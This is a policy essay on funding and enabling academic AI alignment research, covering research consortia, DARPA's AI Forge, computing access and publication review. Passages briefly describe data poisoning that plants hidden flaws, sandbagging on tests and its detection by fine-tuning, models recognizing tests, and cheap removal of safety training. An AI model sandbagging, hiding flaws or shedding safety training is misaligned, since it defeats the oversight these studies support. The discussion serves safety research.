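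The study's weak point is selection. HHMI tries to find people who are about to do outstanding work, and its reviewers may have known about unpublished results. If so, some of the difference would have appeared without the award. HHMI scientists also tended to have more money, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from time and freedom. Prestige is a less serious worry, because *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang, 2014) found that an HHMI appointment only slightly and briefly increased citations of papers the scientist had already published.

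Alignment has fewer researchers with long records, so an institute that copied HHMI exactly would soon run out of obvious candidates or give all its money to the same few groups. It could copy HHMI's timing more easily. For example, it might extend the best quarter of its project grants into a third and fourth year, with no new deliverables, choosing them on the quality of the work rather than on whether it went to plan. Extending theorists' grants would be fairly cheap.

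### Do panels reject new ideas?

Researchers often complain that peer review rewards safe proposals, and there is good experimental evidence that they are at least partly right. Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly assigned 142 experts to score 150 short proposals for medical research. The experts gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own specialties, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws.

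Reviewers may be right to give novel ideas low scores, because many new ideas are bad. The experiment measured reviewers' opinions, and nobody followed all 150 ideas to see which would have worked.

*Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) offers the best defense of peer review. It examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, and found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers, even after controlling for the applicant's past record and institution. Reviewers therefore seem to see something in a proposal that a CV does not show. But *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed the same data and found that, within the top-scoring fifth, scores were poor predictors of which grants would do best. Neither study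 could include the proposals that the NIH rejected.

These studies suggest that reviewers can recognize weak proposals but have trouble ranking strong ones. This matters for any scheme that funds fewer than one applicant in ten. The Alignment Project's final panel had a fairly manageable task, since about 59% of the shortlisted proposals received funding. Sponsors had to make the hard distinctions earlier, when they cut more than 800 short statements to 101.

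Requiring proposals to pass all five criteria makes the problem worse for unusual ideas, because a brilliant proposal with doubtful feasibility fails while one that is adequate on every criterion passes. Letting one reviewer rescue a few proposals each round would correct for this with little downside, as long as that reviewer had to sign a short explanation. The coalition may already provide something similar, because each funder can apply its own criteria and might like a project that the others would reject. But that would help only proposals that had already got past the sponsors.

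## Research forums shared with companies

A panel can choose well among proposals and still fund work that no AI company uses. To reduce that risk, a government can involve companies earlier, so that officials, universities and rival firms agree on a list of problems, share some of the cost and all get the results. Such research is "pre-competitive" if the results come too early, or are too general, to give one firm's product an advantage. American chipmakers tried this on a large scale in the 1980s, and in June 2026 the US government started a version for AI.

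### Why rivals pool research

In the earlier example, a safety study costs $10 million and would save each of six AI companies $3 million. If all six split the bill, each pays $1.67 million and gains $1.33 million. But a company that stays out still saves $3 million if the others fund and publish the study. With five companies paying, each of them gains $1 million, and with four, $0.5 million. With only three, each would pay $3.33 million and lose money. The pool might therefore settle at two free riders and four paying members, who know that the study won't happen if any of them leaves.

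Real companies can't predict their savings this precisely, so any of them can claim to expect little and hope the others will pay. A government contribution can help keep companies in the group. A rule that only members see the results can also do this, but it makes the research less useful to everyone else.

Joint research between competitors also raises antitrust concerns. Congress eased these with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which required courts to consider the benefits of joint research and limited the damages registered ventures could face.

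Choosing subjects is harder. Companies will readily share work on things they all need and none of them sells, but not the methods they compete on. They may also be reluctant to support research that could embarrass them all, even if it would benefit the public. A list of subjects that every company accepts will probably include little work on competitive methods and little research that could embarrass the industry.

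### SEMATECH

Fourteen American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, founded the SEMATECH consortium in 1987, when Japanese firms were overtaking them in memory chips. The federal government contributed about $100 million a year through DARPA, and the members roughly matched it. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent engineers to SEMATECH's site in Austin, Texas.

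SEMATECH's members originally planned to develop better production methods together. But chipmakers compete largely on how well they manufacture, and the best of them had the most to lose by teaching the others. Within about three years, SEMATECH had shifted most of its effort to supporting the companies that make chipmaking equipment. All the members bought from these suppliers, so better machines would help everyone without exposing anyone's methods. Some members disliked the change, and LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992.

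Helping suppliers did not always work either. SEMATECH spent heavily on GCA, a struggling American maker of the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon, but too few chipmakers bought GCA's products, and its parent company closed it in 1993. American chipmakers regained the lead in world sales at about that time, but a trade agreement with Japan and Intel's success with microprocessors also helped, so it is hard to know how much credit SEMATECH deserves.

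In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow studied the narrower question of whether the consortium changed how much its members spent on research. Spending should rise if SEMATECH committed firms to research whose benefits spread to rivals, and fall if it mainly let them share work that each would otherwise have done alone. Comparing members with other American chip firms before and after 1987, they estimated that members cut their research spending by about 9%, or roughly $300 million a year.

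That cut could be good or bad, and the firms' accounts would not show which. Suppose five firms each plan to spend $20 million developing the same test. If a consortium develops it once for $40 million, total spending falls from $100 million to $40 million and no knowledge is lost. Now suppose only one firm planned to develop the test, for $20 million, and the government pays for it instead. The firm keeps its $20 million, but the country gets no extra research and taxpayers have paid for a test the firm would have developed anyway.

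The size of the estimated cut suggests that much of it came from avoiding duplicate research. SEMATECH's whole budget, public and private, was about $200 million a year, so replacing private spending dollar for dollar would not explain a cut of $300 million. But the estimate comes from few firms, and members may have differed from non-members in other ways.

Irwin and Klenow pointed out that reducing duplicate research does not easily justify the subsidy, because if sharing saves members money, they should be willing to pay for it themselves. SEMATECH gave up federal funding after 1996 and kept operating. The subsidy may still have been necessary at the start to get fourteen rivals to cooperate, a possibility their study could not test.

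The firms kept control over research topics. Although the government paid half the costs, the firms' reluctance to share production methods was enough to change the consortium's purpose. Universities had a small role and could easily stay out, because the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department funded related work separately.

### The Alvey Programme

Britain's Alvey Programme (1983–88) gave universities a much larger part. The government set it up in response to Japan's plan for a "fifth generation" of intelligent computers, and it covered AI, chips, software engineering and the design of easy-to-use systems. It cost about £350 million, of which the government provided £200 million. Public money covered all of a university's costs but only half of a firm's.

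Most Alvey projects joined firms with a university, so an academic usually needed to find companies that liked the topic. But some projects were purely academic and had an industrial "uncle", a company that followed the work and gave advice without paying for it. This is a good arrangement for alignment research because the academics hear early whether a method could work on a real product, and the company can't end the project by withdrawing its money.

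In the official evaluation, published in 1991, Ken Guy, Luke Georghiou and colleagues found that the programme had met many of its technical goals, strengthened university research and got firms and academics used to working together. But it did little to make Britain's computer industry more competitive. Japan's Fujitsu took control of ICL, the country's main computer manufacturer, in 1990. Turning results into products required investment and management that the programme could not supply, and many firms did not supply them either.

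An alignment forum could produce good papers and lasting friendships and still fail if companies go on training their models as before. It would help to ask each company at the start what result would make it change its practice.

### AI Forge

DARPA and the National Science Foundation launched AI Forge on 1 June 2026, working with US CAISI, which has since become CAISSI. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced a forum of universities, companies and government bodies to "fund, guide, and manage" university-led projects lasting up to a year. The programme manager, Matthew Marge, argued that some problems need both AI companies, which have the models and computing power, and universities, which do deep research and train future staff.

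The research agenda came out of a workshop in January 2026. DARPA writes in *AI Forge*, its guide for applicants, that eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and other officials agreed on what mattered most. University researchers will do the work, but DARPA does not mention them among the participants. The first list had 15 challenges in three areas, which DARPA calls thrusts. DARPA planned to update the list every six months. By October a second list had nine challenges, according to *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* by GovSignals, the company that runs the forum's online platform.

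| Thrust | First list, June 2026 | Second list, by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causes of a model's behavior; failures after long interactions; automated explanations; tracing an agent's decisions; judging AI-produced science | Predicting failures; establishing their causes |
| Control | Models that know when to ask for help; records of a system's components; containing agents; intervening while they run; tests that predict real performance | Enforcing authorized limits; keeping systems steerable as objectives change; automated research and development |
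| Adversarial robustness | Poisoned training data; attackers who adapt; groups of agents with subverted members; systems that keep learning; credible benchmarks | Adaptive attackers; staying secure and available through attacks |
| Assurance | – | Verifying science beyond human expertise; keeping evidence of reliability up to date |

Much of this is alignment research under another name. DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", and it blames many failures on training objectives that don't capture what people wanted, as in OpenAI's boat race example. One challenge is to build models that recognize the limits of their competence and stop to ask a person when the stakes are high.

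Several of the challenges suit universities. One concerns AI agents that fail only after a long series of steps. An agent might misread a file at step 3, for example, and delete the wrong records at step 300. DARPA wants methods that can find the original mistake and test the explanation without access to the model's internals, so academics could work on them without a company handing over its model.

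Another deals with poisoned training data, which can give a model a hidden flaw that appears only in certain circumstances. DARPA notes that an attacker may need only a small number of files, however large the dataset. If 300 files are enough, they make up 0.03% of a dataset of a million files but only 0.00003% of one with a billion. Checking every file becomes less practical as datasets grow, so the challenge is to build models that stay safe even when some of the data is poisoned.

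### Would companies have done this anyway?

The official case for AI Forge is that private industry underfunds these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. That is believable for intelligence agencies' unusual needs, such as an agent that handles data at several levels of secrecy. It is less convincing for attacks on AI agents, since any company that sells an agent to banks has good reason to stop criminals from hijacking it.

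DARPA also hopes that the projects will reduce the risk of these research directions enough for AI companies to invest in them. That would be better than what Irwin and Klenow found at SEMATECH, but it will be hard to check whether it happens, because AI companies seldom publish what they spend on a particular kind of safety research. Before a topic goes on the list, the organizers could ask each company what it already spends on that topic and what it would do without the programme. Companies might slant their answers, but a later evaluator would have a baseline to compare with the results.

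The companies do not seem to have kept uncomfortable subjects off the list, which mentions deception, agents whose goals drift, and models that learn to recognize when they are being tested. But the list has no challenge on checking whether companies' published safety claims are true, although better benchmarks would help outsiders do that. When a group works by consensus, a determined objector can often keep a topic out, and the public sees only the topics that remain.

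DARPA offers AI companies the chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems". Companies know a lot about testing their own models, so their involvement could make the tests more realistic, but it could also produce tests that suit the companies. Later evidence on company-funded research may help in judging how likely that is.

The agenda also contains some of the government's own assumptions. One challenge on the first list was to secure military AI systems that learn continuously in the field, on the premise that the benefits of such learning outweigh the risks. A researcher who doubted this premise could not propose to test it under that challenge. The second list has no separate challenge on continual learning, though the subject could still fit under its broader headings.

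### How a university gets an AI Forge project

Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the forum, and a Governing Council selects the teams. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, Riverside issues a call for submissions and passes the universities' responses to the council, which picks some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then selects the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winner. After 12 months, the teams demonstrate their results to the council.

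GovSignals lists DARPA, the National Science Foundation, US CAISI and ten other government sponsors, mostly military or intelligence bodies. It names no AI company as a participant and does not list the council's members. If companies will help "guide" the projects, the organizers should publish the council's membership and voting rules so applicants know whether a company can reject a proposal that might hurt its business.

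Universities make the first selection, before the council does. Each university can submit one five-page abstract per cycle, addressing one challenge. If it sends more, only the first valid one counts. A university with ten interested groups must therefore reject nine before any outside expert reads their ideas. Its administration must also endorse the abstract in writing. Having universities choose first saves the council time, but a vice president for research may know little about AI and has good reason to back the best-known professor.

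Universities had already needed to coordinate their responses to DARPA's June request for information, because it barred individual faculty from replying. The University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, for example, asked researchers across campus to describe relevant work for one joint response. DARPA received nearly 130 responses.

In that request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project and expected to make "several" awards a year. The first call set a lower ceiling of $1.5 million, including overhead. At a university that adds 50% to direct costs for overhead, that leaves $1 million for salaries, students and travel. Teams request cloud computing or model credits separately, so these don't come out of the budget. Such an award is much more for a single year than most alignment researchers get from a public grant.

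It still lasts only one year and ends in a demonstration, which carries the same risks as the public tests of DARPA's driverless vehicle. The council should say in advance that a negative result can count as success.

The terms for sharing results are strict. DARPA told universities not to reply if they would not accept a shared framework for intellectual property. GovSignals says that projects should release their results under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify the software and also covers the contributors' patents. Open licensing is probably the programme's best feature for public-interest research, because companies outside the forum and universities that never applied could also use the results. A license does not remove other restrictions that may apply to publication.

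GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* lists the first cycle as closed, but the platform showed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. In October, GovSignals promised the next schedule for the 23rd. If all 129 institutions applied and the council made six awards, fewer than 5% would succeed, and this rate excludes groups that their own universities turned down.

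The frequent updates to the list of challenges could also be a problem. Calls are due about every six months, and an unsuccessful team can revise its idea and try again only if the idea fits the new list. The second list came within five months of the first and cut the number of challenges from 15 to nine. A team that spent the summer on a plan to secure groups of AI agents would have to fit it under a broader heading in the autumn.

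Academics can refuse AI Forge easily enough, and skipping one cycle does not affect a university's eligibility for the next. They have less power to reject a particular topic and propose another. An AI Forge abstract must address one of the listed challenges, whereas the Alignment Project accepts ideas outside its published list. Setting aside one or two awards per cycle for open topics that no company or agency could veto would be an easy correction.

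### The NIST AI Consortium

The NIST AI Consortium is larger than AI Forge and asks for contributions instead of awarding grants. An organization applies by describing what it could contribute (NIST, 2026). Foreign organizations can apply, but individuals cannot. NIST screens applicants and said it would accept qualified ones on a first-come, first-served basis.

Members then sign a CRADA, which brings them no funding. The agreement restricts public statements, as described earlier, and must name everyone who takes part, even people who help only informally or briefly. New people have to wait until NIST has signed an amendment that names them. This is a nuisance for a company with a stable team, but if a professor's students change every semester, a student could finish the work before having permission to start.

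In return, a university gets to join discussions that may affect how the industry measures AI. One task group writes "zero drafts", early versions of technical standards that NIST will submit to private standards organizations. A specialist in measurement has good reason to join, because noticing a bad test at this stage could stop thousands of companies from using it later.

The consortium's record so far is thin. NIST credits it with "laying a foundation" for measuring AI around the world, but did not cite a finished standard or dataset when it announced the consortium's new name. In July 2026, NIST said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" the following month, which suggests little had been happening.

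Its purpose has also moved away from safety. The original consortium had working groups on the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, dangerous capabilities, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and safety and security. In March 2025, Wired reported that a revised member agreement dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, removed work on labeling synthetic content, and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". The version announced in May 2026 focuses on measurement, innovation and adoption, including wider use of American AI.

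Some safety work remains. NIST restarted the group on chemical and biological security. Another group works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, on problems such as leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. It aims to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysis, but its results could be useful elsewhere too.

NIST sets the scope, so no company has a formal veto over topics, but companies can still stall a group by declining to contribute the models or data it needs. When NIST changed the terms, it told existing members that they did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. A university that had joined to work on AI safety had to accept a different purpose or leave. Academics lose no grant by refusing the new terms, but their freedom to refuse gives them little bargaining power.

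## Computing power and access to AI models

A university group with a grant can pay salaries and rent computers but may still be unable to study the strongest AI models. Training one costs far more than any grant described so far. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also keep their models' weights private. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often many billions of them. Anyone who has them can run the model, examine its internal computations and change it.

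Money doesn't solve some other problems. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent tests for most sensitive flaws. Some researchers had lost their accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Developers also often don't disclose their training data, so when a model does well on a safety test, an outsider may not know whether it learned to behave well or the test was in its training data.

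### Two earlier shared facilities

ARPA's computing office had a similar shortage in the late 1960s. Every group it funded wanted a large computer, and the office could not keep buying them. So it decided to build the ARPANET, a network that would let researchers at one site use machines at another. The engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman built the equipment that routed the traffic, under a first contract worth about $1 million. The network linked four sites by the end of 1969. Some universities did not want strangers using up their computers' time, but ARPA was paying for the computers and pressed them to join.

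Researchers used remote computers less than ARPA had expected and sent far more email. The network still changed the field, because groups could share programs and drafts quickly, and networking became a research subject. But ARPA mostly connected its own contractors. At the end of the 1970s, most American computer science departments were still not connected, and a connection cost roughly $100,000 a year. In 1981, the National Science Foundation (NSF) began funding a cheaper network, CSNET, to connect the rest.

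Manufacturing was the main expense in chip design. A factory prints circuits on a silicon wafer using a set of templates called masks, and a production run costs about the same whether the wafer holds one design or 50. In 1981, DARPA set up a service called MOSIS at the University of Southern California. It collected designs over the ARPANET, packed many onto each wafer, sent the work to commercial factories and returned finished chips, typically within a few months. A $60,000 run shared by 50 designs would cost $1,200 per design. DARPA and NSF paid for many of the university users, including students.

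MOSIS let students design a chip and find out whether it worked. It made early versions of the Berkeley and Stanford processors whose designs companies soon adopted, and later handled tens of thousands of designs. It also influenced how people worked, because designs had to follow simplified rules that several factories could handle. Xerox had already tried shared runs with university classes in 1979, so DARPA's main contribution was making the service permanent and widely available.

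An institute could share training runs in a similar way. For example, it could spend £3 million training a model with several hidden flaws, then give the weights to 60 university groups and ask them to find the flaws. This would cost £50,000 per group, and the groups' methods would be easy to compare because they all studied the same model. The comparison with MOSIS doesn't hold for commercial models, because chip manufacturers were willing to sell space on their production lines, while an AI company can refuse to share its weights. The institute would therefore have to train its own model or adapt one whose weights are public.

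### Computing that academics can get now

UK AISI can give Alignment Project grantees credits for cloud computing and for queries to commercial models. Amazon supplies some of the computing, and Transformer also named Anthropic as a supplier. This support could give the companies some influence over the research. Grantees can request dedicated hardware for security or safety reasons, according to UK AISI's answers to applicants. But they cannot spend the grant on equipment meant mainly for use after the project ends, so the grant will not fix a laboratory's long-term lack of equipment.

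Britain's AI Research Resource is much larger. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* puts investment in its Bristol and Cambridge computers at about £350 million by 2030. Researchers pay nothing, but projects must take place in the UK, so the Alignment Project's many foreign grantees cannot use it.

The easiest way to get access is the Gateway route, which Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes as a rolling call with prompt decisions. It provides up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months (one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), enough to keep four or five processors running constantly. That would support many experiments on small models.

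Larger projects had to use the UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026. It offered up to 8 million GPU hours in total, equal to about two months of the full capacity of Isambard-AI, the Bristol computer. A single project could request up to 1.4 million. The priority areas were scientific uses of AI, such as fusion energy, materials and medical research. Neither safety nor alignment was on the list, though an alignment project might have fitted under "novel algorithms". An earlier call, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), included fundamental AI research and national security, but not AI safety by name.

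One part of the British government is therefore paying academics to work on alignment while another allocates its largest research computers to other subjects. UK AISI could ask for a share of the computing time to be reserved for alignment research. Even 5% of the open access call would be 400,000 GPU hours, enough for 40 projects of the largest Gateway size.

The call's selection process is worth copying. Applicants reviewed up to five proposals from other applicants, and UK Research and Innovation planned to use a partial lottery among proposals that passed a quality threshold. This fits the evidence that reviewers can spot weak proposals but have trouble ranking strong ones. Two of the call's terms suit alignment research less well. Applicants had to show previous GPU use, which is hard for a newcomer from economics or mathematics, and the government could pause a project when it urgently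 needed the machine.

The United States began piloting the National AI Research Resource in 2024. It has supported more than 800 projects with help from over 25 companies and nonprofits, according to *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026). In September 2026, NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would run a permanent operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will manage the national portal, coordinate the organizations that supply computing and data, train users, and move suitable parts of the pilot into long-term use. A month earlier, NSF had announced $100 million for regional computing hubs. The hubs are for AI-enabled science in general, so alignment researchers will probably have to compete with chemists and biologists for computing time.

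### Queries, fine-tuning and weights

Even with a supercomputer, a researcher cannot run a closed model herself, so what she can learn about it depends on what its developer lets her do.

| Access | What a researcher can do | Alignment questions this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Does it cheat on tasks? Does it behave differently when a prompt looks like a test? |
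| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples, usually through the company's own service | How easily can training undo safe behavior? Is the model hiding an ability? |
| Weights | Run, inspect and alter the model on her own computers | What happens inside it when it deceives someone? Does a change to its internal workings make it safer? |

Outside testers can usually only query a model, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls "black-box access". This makes rare failures hard to study, since a tester may need a huge number of attempts to see one. Some developers could greatly reduce this work by also revealing the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. A tester could then calculate the likelihood of a particular dangerous answer by multiplying the probabilities of its words, without querying the model until the answer appears. However, the tester must already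 know which answer to look for.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this intermediate level "grey-box" access. The paper also explains that companies hesitate to offer it because outsiders can use the probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design.

Fine-tuning can help detect sandbagging, or deliberate failure on a test. Suppose a model scores 20% in chemistry, and training on a few dozen correct answers raises its score on new questions to 80%. So few examples could hardly account for that much improvement, which means the model could probably already answer most of the questions. A tester who could only query the model, and not fine-tune it, might have accepted the 20% score.

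A researcher with a model's weights can investigate what causes its behavior. If a certain pattern of internal activity appears whenever the model recognizes a test, she can suppress the pattern and see whether the model then behaves worse. This would be useful for the ELLIS Institute project on how models detect tests. But researchers cannot determine the training data from the weights, and some questions require control of the training itself. Baines and colleagues had to train a model twice to show that changing 2% of the examples ruined its good behavior.

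A serious drawback of public weights is that people can remove a model's safety training, and the company can't recall weights they have already downloaded. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment that removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B model for under $200 of computing. Other researchers have done something similar through a closed model's fine-tuning service, but a company can shut down such a service.

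As a compromise, the developer of a closed model can keep the weights on its own computers and let approved researchers remotely run certain experiments on the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues think this could provide many of the benefits of full access. It would suit academics who know what they want to measure, but it is less useful for exploratory work because the developer has to support each kind of experiment in advance.

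### Early access stays inside the institutes

No institute appears to pass its own pre-release access on to academics. UK AISI lists only funding, credits, advice and, for commercial projects, private investment as support for Alignment Project grantees. The announced terms of the US testing agreements don't extend to universities either.

Even if the companies agreed, academics would have too little time. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI itself had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A university could spend longer than that getting permission to start. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define this in practical terms.

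An institute could bring in a few academics as temporary staff, though they might have to accept its limits on what they publish. It would help more academics by negotiating access to older models. Companies often replace models within months, which can make an experiment impossible to repeat. A company might also give grantees deeper access to a model it no longer sells, because that model is less commercially sensitive. The results would be slightly out of date, but most academic work on alignment does not need the newest model.

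### What a grant buys at OpenAI's rate of use

Academics increasingly need AI models as research assistants as well as objects of study. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in November that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The average Alignment Project grant is about £450,000, or $603,000 at $1.34 to the pound. If spent entirely on AI, the grant would pay for about 250 days of use at that rate, roughly one working year for one person.

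A grant also has to cover salaries. Two researchers working for 18 months put in about 660 days between them. Matching OpenAI's median daily spending on AI over those days would cost nearly $1.6 million (£1.2 million), which is more than the fund's usual maximum even before salaries. If they set aside a third of an average grant for AI, they could each spend about $300 a day, an eighth of the OpenAI figure.

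The figure is also changing quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's median was just over $600 a day in mid-August, and Emberson describes the recent trend in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users run up bills of $23,000 a day. At that rate, the whole grant would last 26 days.

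However, Roodman (2026) estimated in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continues, work that costs $2,400 today will cost about $185 in a year. But OpenAI's researchers have used cheaper AI to do more, and their academic competitors will probably want to do the same.

This does not mean every alignment grant should be several times larger, because list prices overstate what the AI costs OpenAI, and much of its researchers' work involves running large experiments that a university would not attempt. A theorist may be able to do excellent work with a small fraction of this budget. An institute should therefore budget for AI use separately from salaries, allocate much more to experimental projects than to theoretical ones, and keep some credits in reserve. An 18-month budget fixed at the start will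 almost certainly be wrong, so it would be sensible to review it every few months.

### Legal protection for independent testers

Some access would cost an institute almost nothing. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to people who test released models in good faith. Under a legal safe harbor, companies would not sue researchers who follow agreed rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, they would not suspend those researchers' accounts for the testing. There is a precedent in computer security, where the US Justice Department advised prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith researchers.

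The proposal's evidence is only suggestive. Its claim that researchers avoid sensitive topics is based on informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who would benefit from the protection. It does not show how common suspensions are, and companies may have changed their terms since 2024. But even a few suspensions could deter a doctoral student whose thesis depends on one account.

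Companies can fairly object that a criminal's prompts may look exactly like a tester's. If anyone could avoid suspension by claiming to do research, monitoring for misuse would be much less effective. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies either let trusted universities or nonprofits approve accounts in advance, or explain each suspension and allow appeals. Advance approval is better for dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, because an appeal comes too late to stop a real attacker. However, it could exclude independent researchers who have no university to vouch for them.

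Privacy is a narrower problem. Testers have sometimes made models reveal personal information from their training data, which could harm the people it describes even if the testers meant well. The rules could require testers to stop once they have shown that a leak exists, report it privately and delete what they found.

Trade secrets are a stronger objection to deeper access than to a safe harbor, since someone testing a released model gets nothing that a paying customer doesn't. For deeper access, Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, records of everything a tester does and, where necessary, supervised rooms on the company's premises. They think leaks are unlikely and the risks probably manageable, largely because other industries handle similar ones. I would be more cautious about model weights, because a single theft could put a dangerous model permanently out of anyone's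 control.

A state AI safety institute is well placed to arrange protection for grantees who test companies' models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon already belong to the Alignment Project's coalition, and UK AISI checks the organizations it funds. UK AISI could ask each company to promise in writing not to sue grantees or suspend their accounts for tests described in an approved proposal. Because of the checks, the companies would not have to trust strangers, and grantees could look for embarrassing flaws without risking the accounts they need to finish their projects.

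## What researchers may publish

A grantee who finds a flaw in a company's model, or proves that a favored safety method cannot work, must be free to publish. Sponsors often ask for prepublication review, the right to see a paper before it appears and sometimes to change or stop it. Governments have good reasons to want this for a few results but are easily tempted to use it for many more. An instructive dispute began in the 1970s, when American academics started publishing research on cryptography, the science of codes, and the National Security Agency (NSA) tried to block some of it.

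### The NSA and academic cryptography

The NSA deciphers foreign communications and protects those of the US government. It had little academic competition until businesses began sending sensitive data by wire and needed codes of their own. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. Older codes required two people to share a secret key before they could write to each other. With public-key cryptography, each person publishes one key for locking messages and keeps another secret for unlocking them, so strangers can communicate securely. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised a practical version, RSA. It works because two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product.

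The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, and that published research would expose weaknesses in American ones. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) noted that code machines stay in use for decades, so a theoretical advance could force the government to replace equipment early. But secrecy could also harm national security, because American businesses needed strong codes to protect against fraud and sabotage.

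The National Security Agency (NSA) first tried to control research on codes through its funding. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) dates the dispute to 1975, when the NSA claimed that it alone could fund such research and tried to stop all National Science Foundation (NSF) grants for it. NSF's lawyers found no basis for the claim. In 1977 NSF agreed to let the NSA comment on relevant proposals, but said it would not accept objections without reasons.

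In 1977, an NSA employee wrote to an engineering society from his home address, warning that presenting papers at an upcoming conference might break arms export law. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee agreed. The conference went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers because universities were more willing to defend faculty in court. In 1978, the Justice Department advised that using the export rules to stop academics from publishing ideas about cryptography was unconstitutional, although its opinion did not bind other agencies.

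Patent law gave the government stronger power to restrict publication. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and his university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later, the Patent Office ordered him to keep the invention's principles secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason, end date or route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. After protests and wide press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October. *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) points to a history in which the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, explains that he chose to "err on the side of national security" in the scrambler case.

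In the summer of 1980, NSA director Bobby Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA thought that publishing the likely results would seriously damage national security. It suggested that both men get their funding from the NSA instead, which would have given them a sponsor with the power to classify their work.

That December, NSF itself funded Adleman, on the new condition that he show it any result that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing. MIT would not accept this wording for Rivest. It thought the condition unnecessary, since it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists for comment. Rivest got his grant in September 1981, more than a year after the NSA's letters, on terms both sides accepted.

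### Voluntary review

Meanwhile the American Council on Education, an association of universities, had set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because none had obtained a security clearance for the task and they could not judge how much secrecy the country needed.

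In 1981 the group proposed that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA when submitting them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain any requested change as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to follow the committee's advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge useful in real code systems, and he expected a voluntary scheme to become compulsory.

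Accounts conflict on how well the scheme worked. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers submitted by 1982. The NSA had concerns about only two, and settled both with the authors. Pierce, quoting the journalist James Bamford, wrote that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme. In a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year, 46 is a lot, but MIT's habit of sending everything may explain many of them. Pierce was also arguing for a law that would replace the export rules with a limited system of prepublication review, and so had a reason to stress the failings of a voluntary one. The scheme probably burdened most authors very little and gave the NSA no real assurance. The agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper could slip through, since others would be reading it while the NSA was still deciding.

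Earlier attempts at voluntary censorship suggest that it works best when the government asks for little. Pierce notes that reporters in the Second World War generally followed a narrow official code naming the kinds of military information to leave out. In 1954 the government asked businesses not to send "strategic" but unclassified data abroad, and the effort largely failed.

### What the open field produced

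RSA and Diffie and Hellman's method went on to protect online purchases, private messages and software updates. Researchers at the British signals agency GCHQ had discovered public-key cryptography first, in secret. James Ellis worked out the idea by 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found the equivalent of RSA in 1973. GCHQ did not reveal this until 1997, when the academics' versions were already in everyday use.

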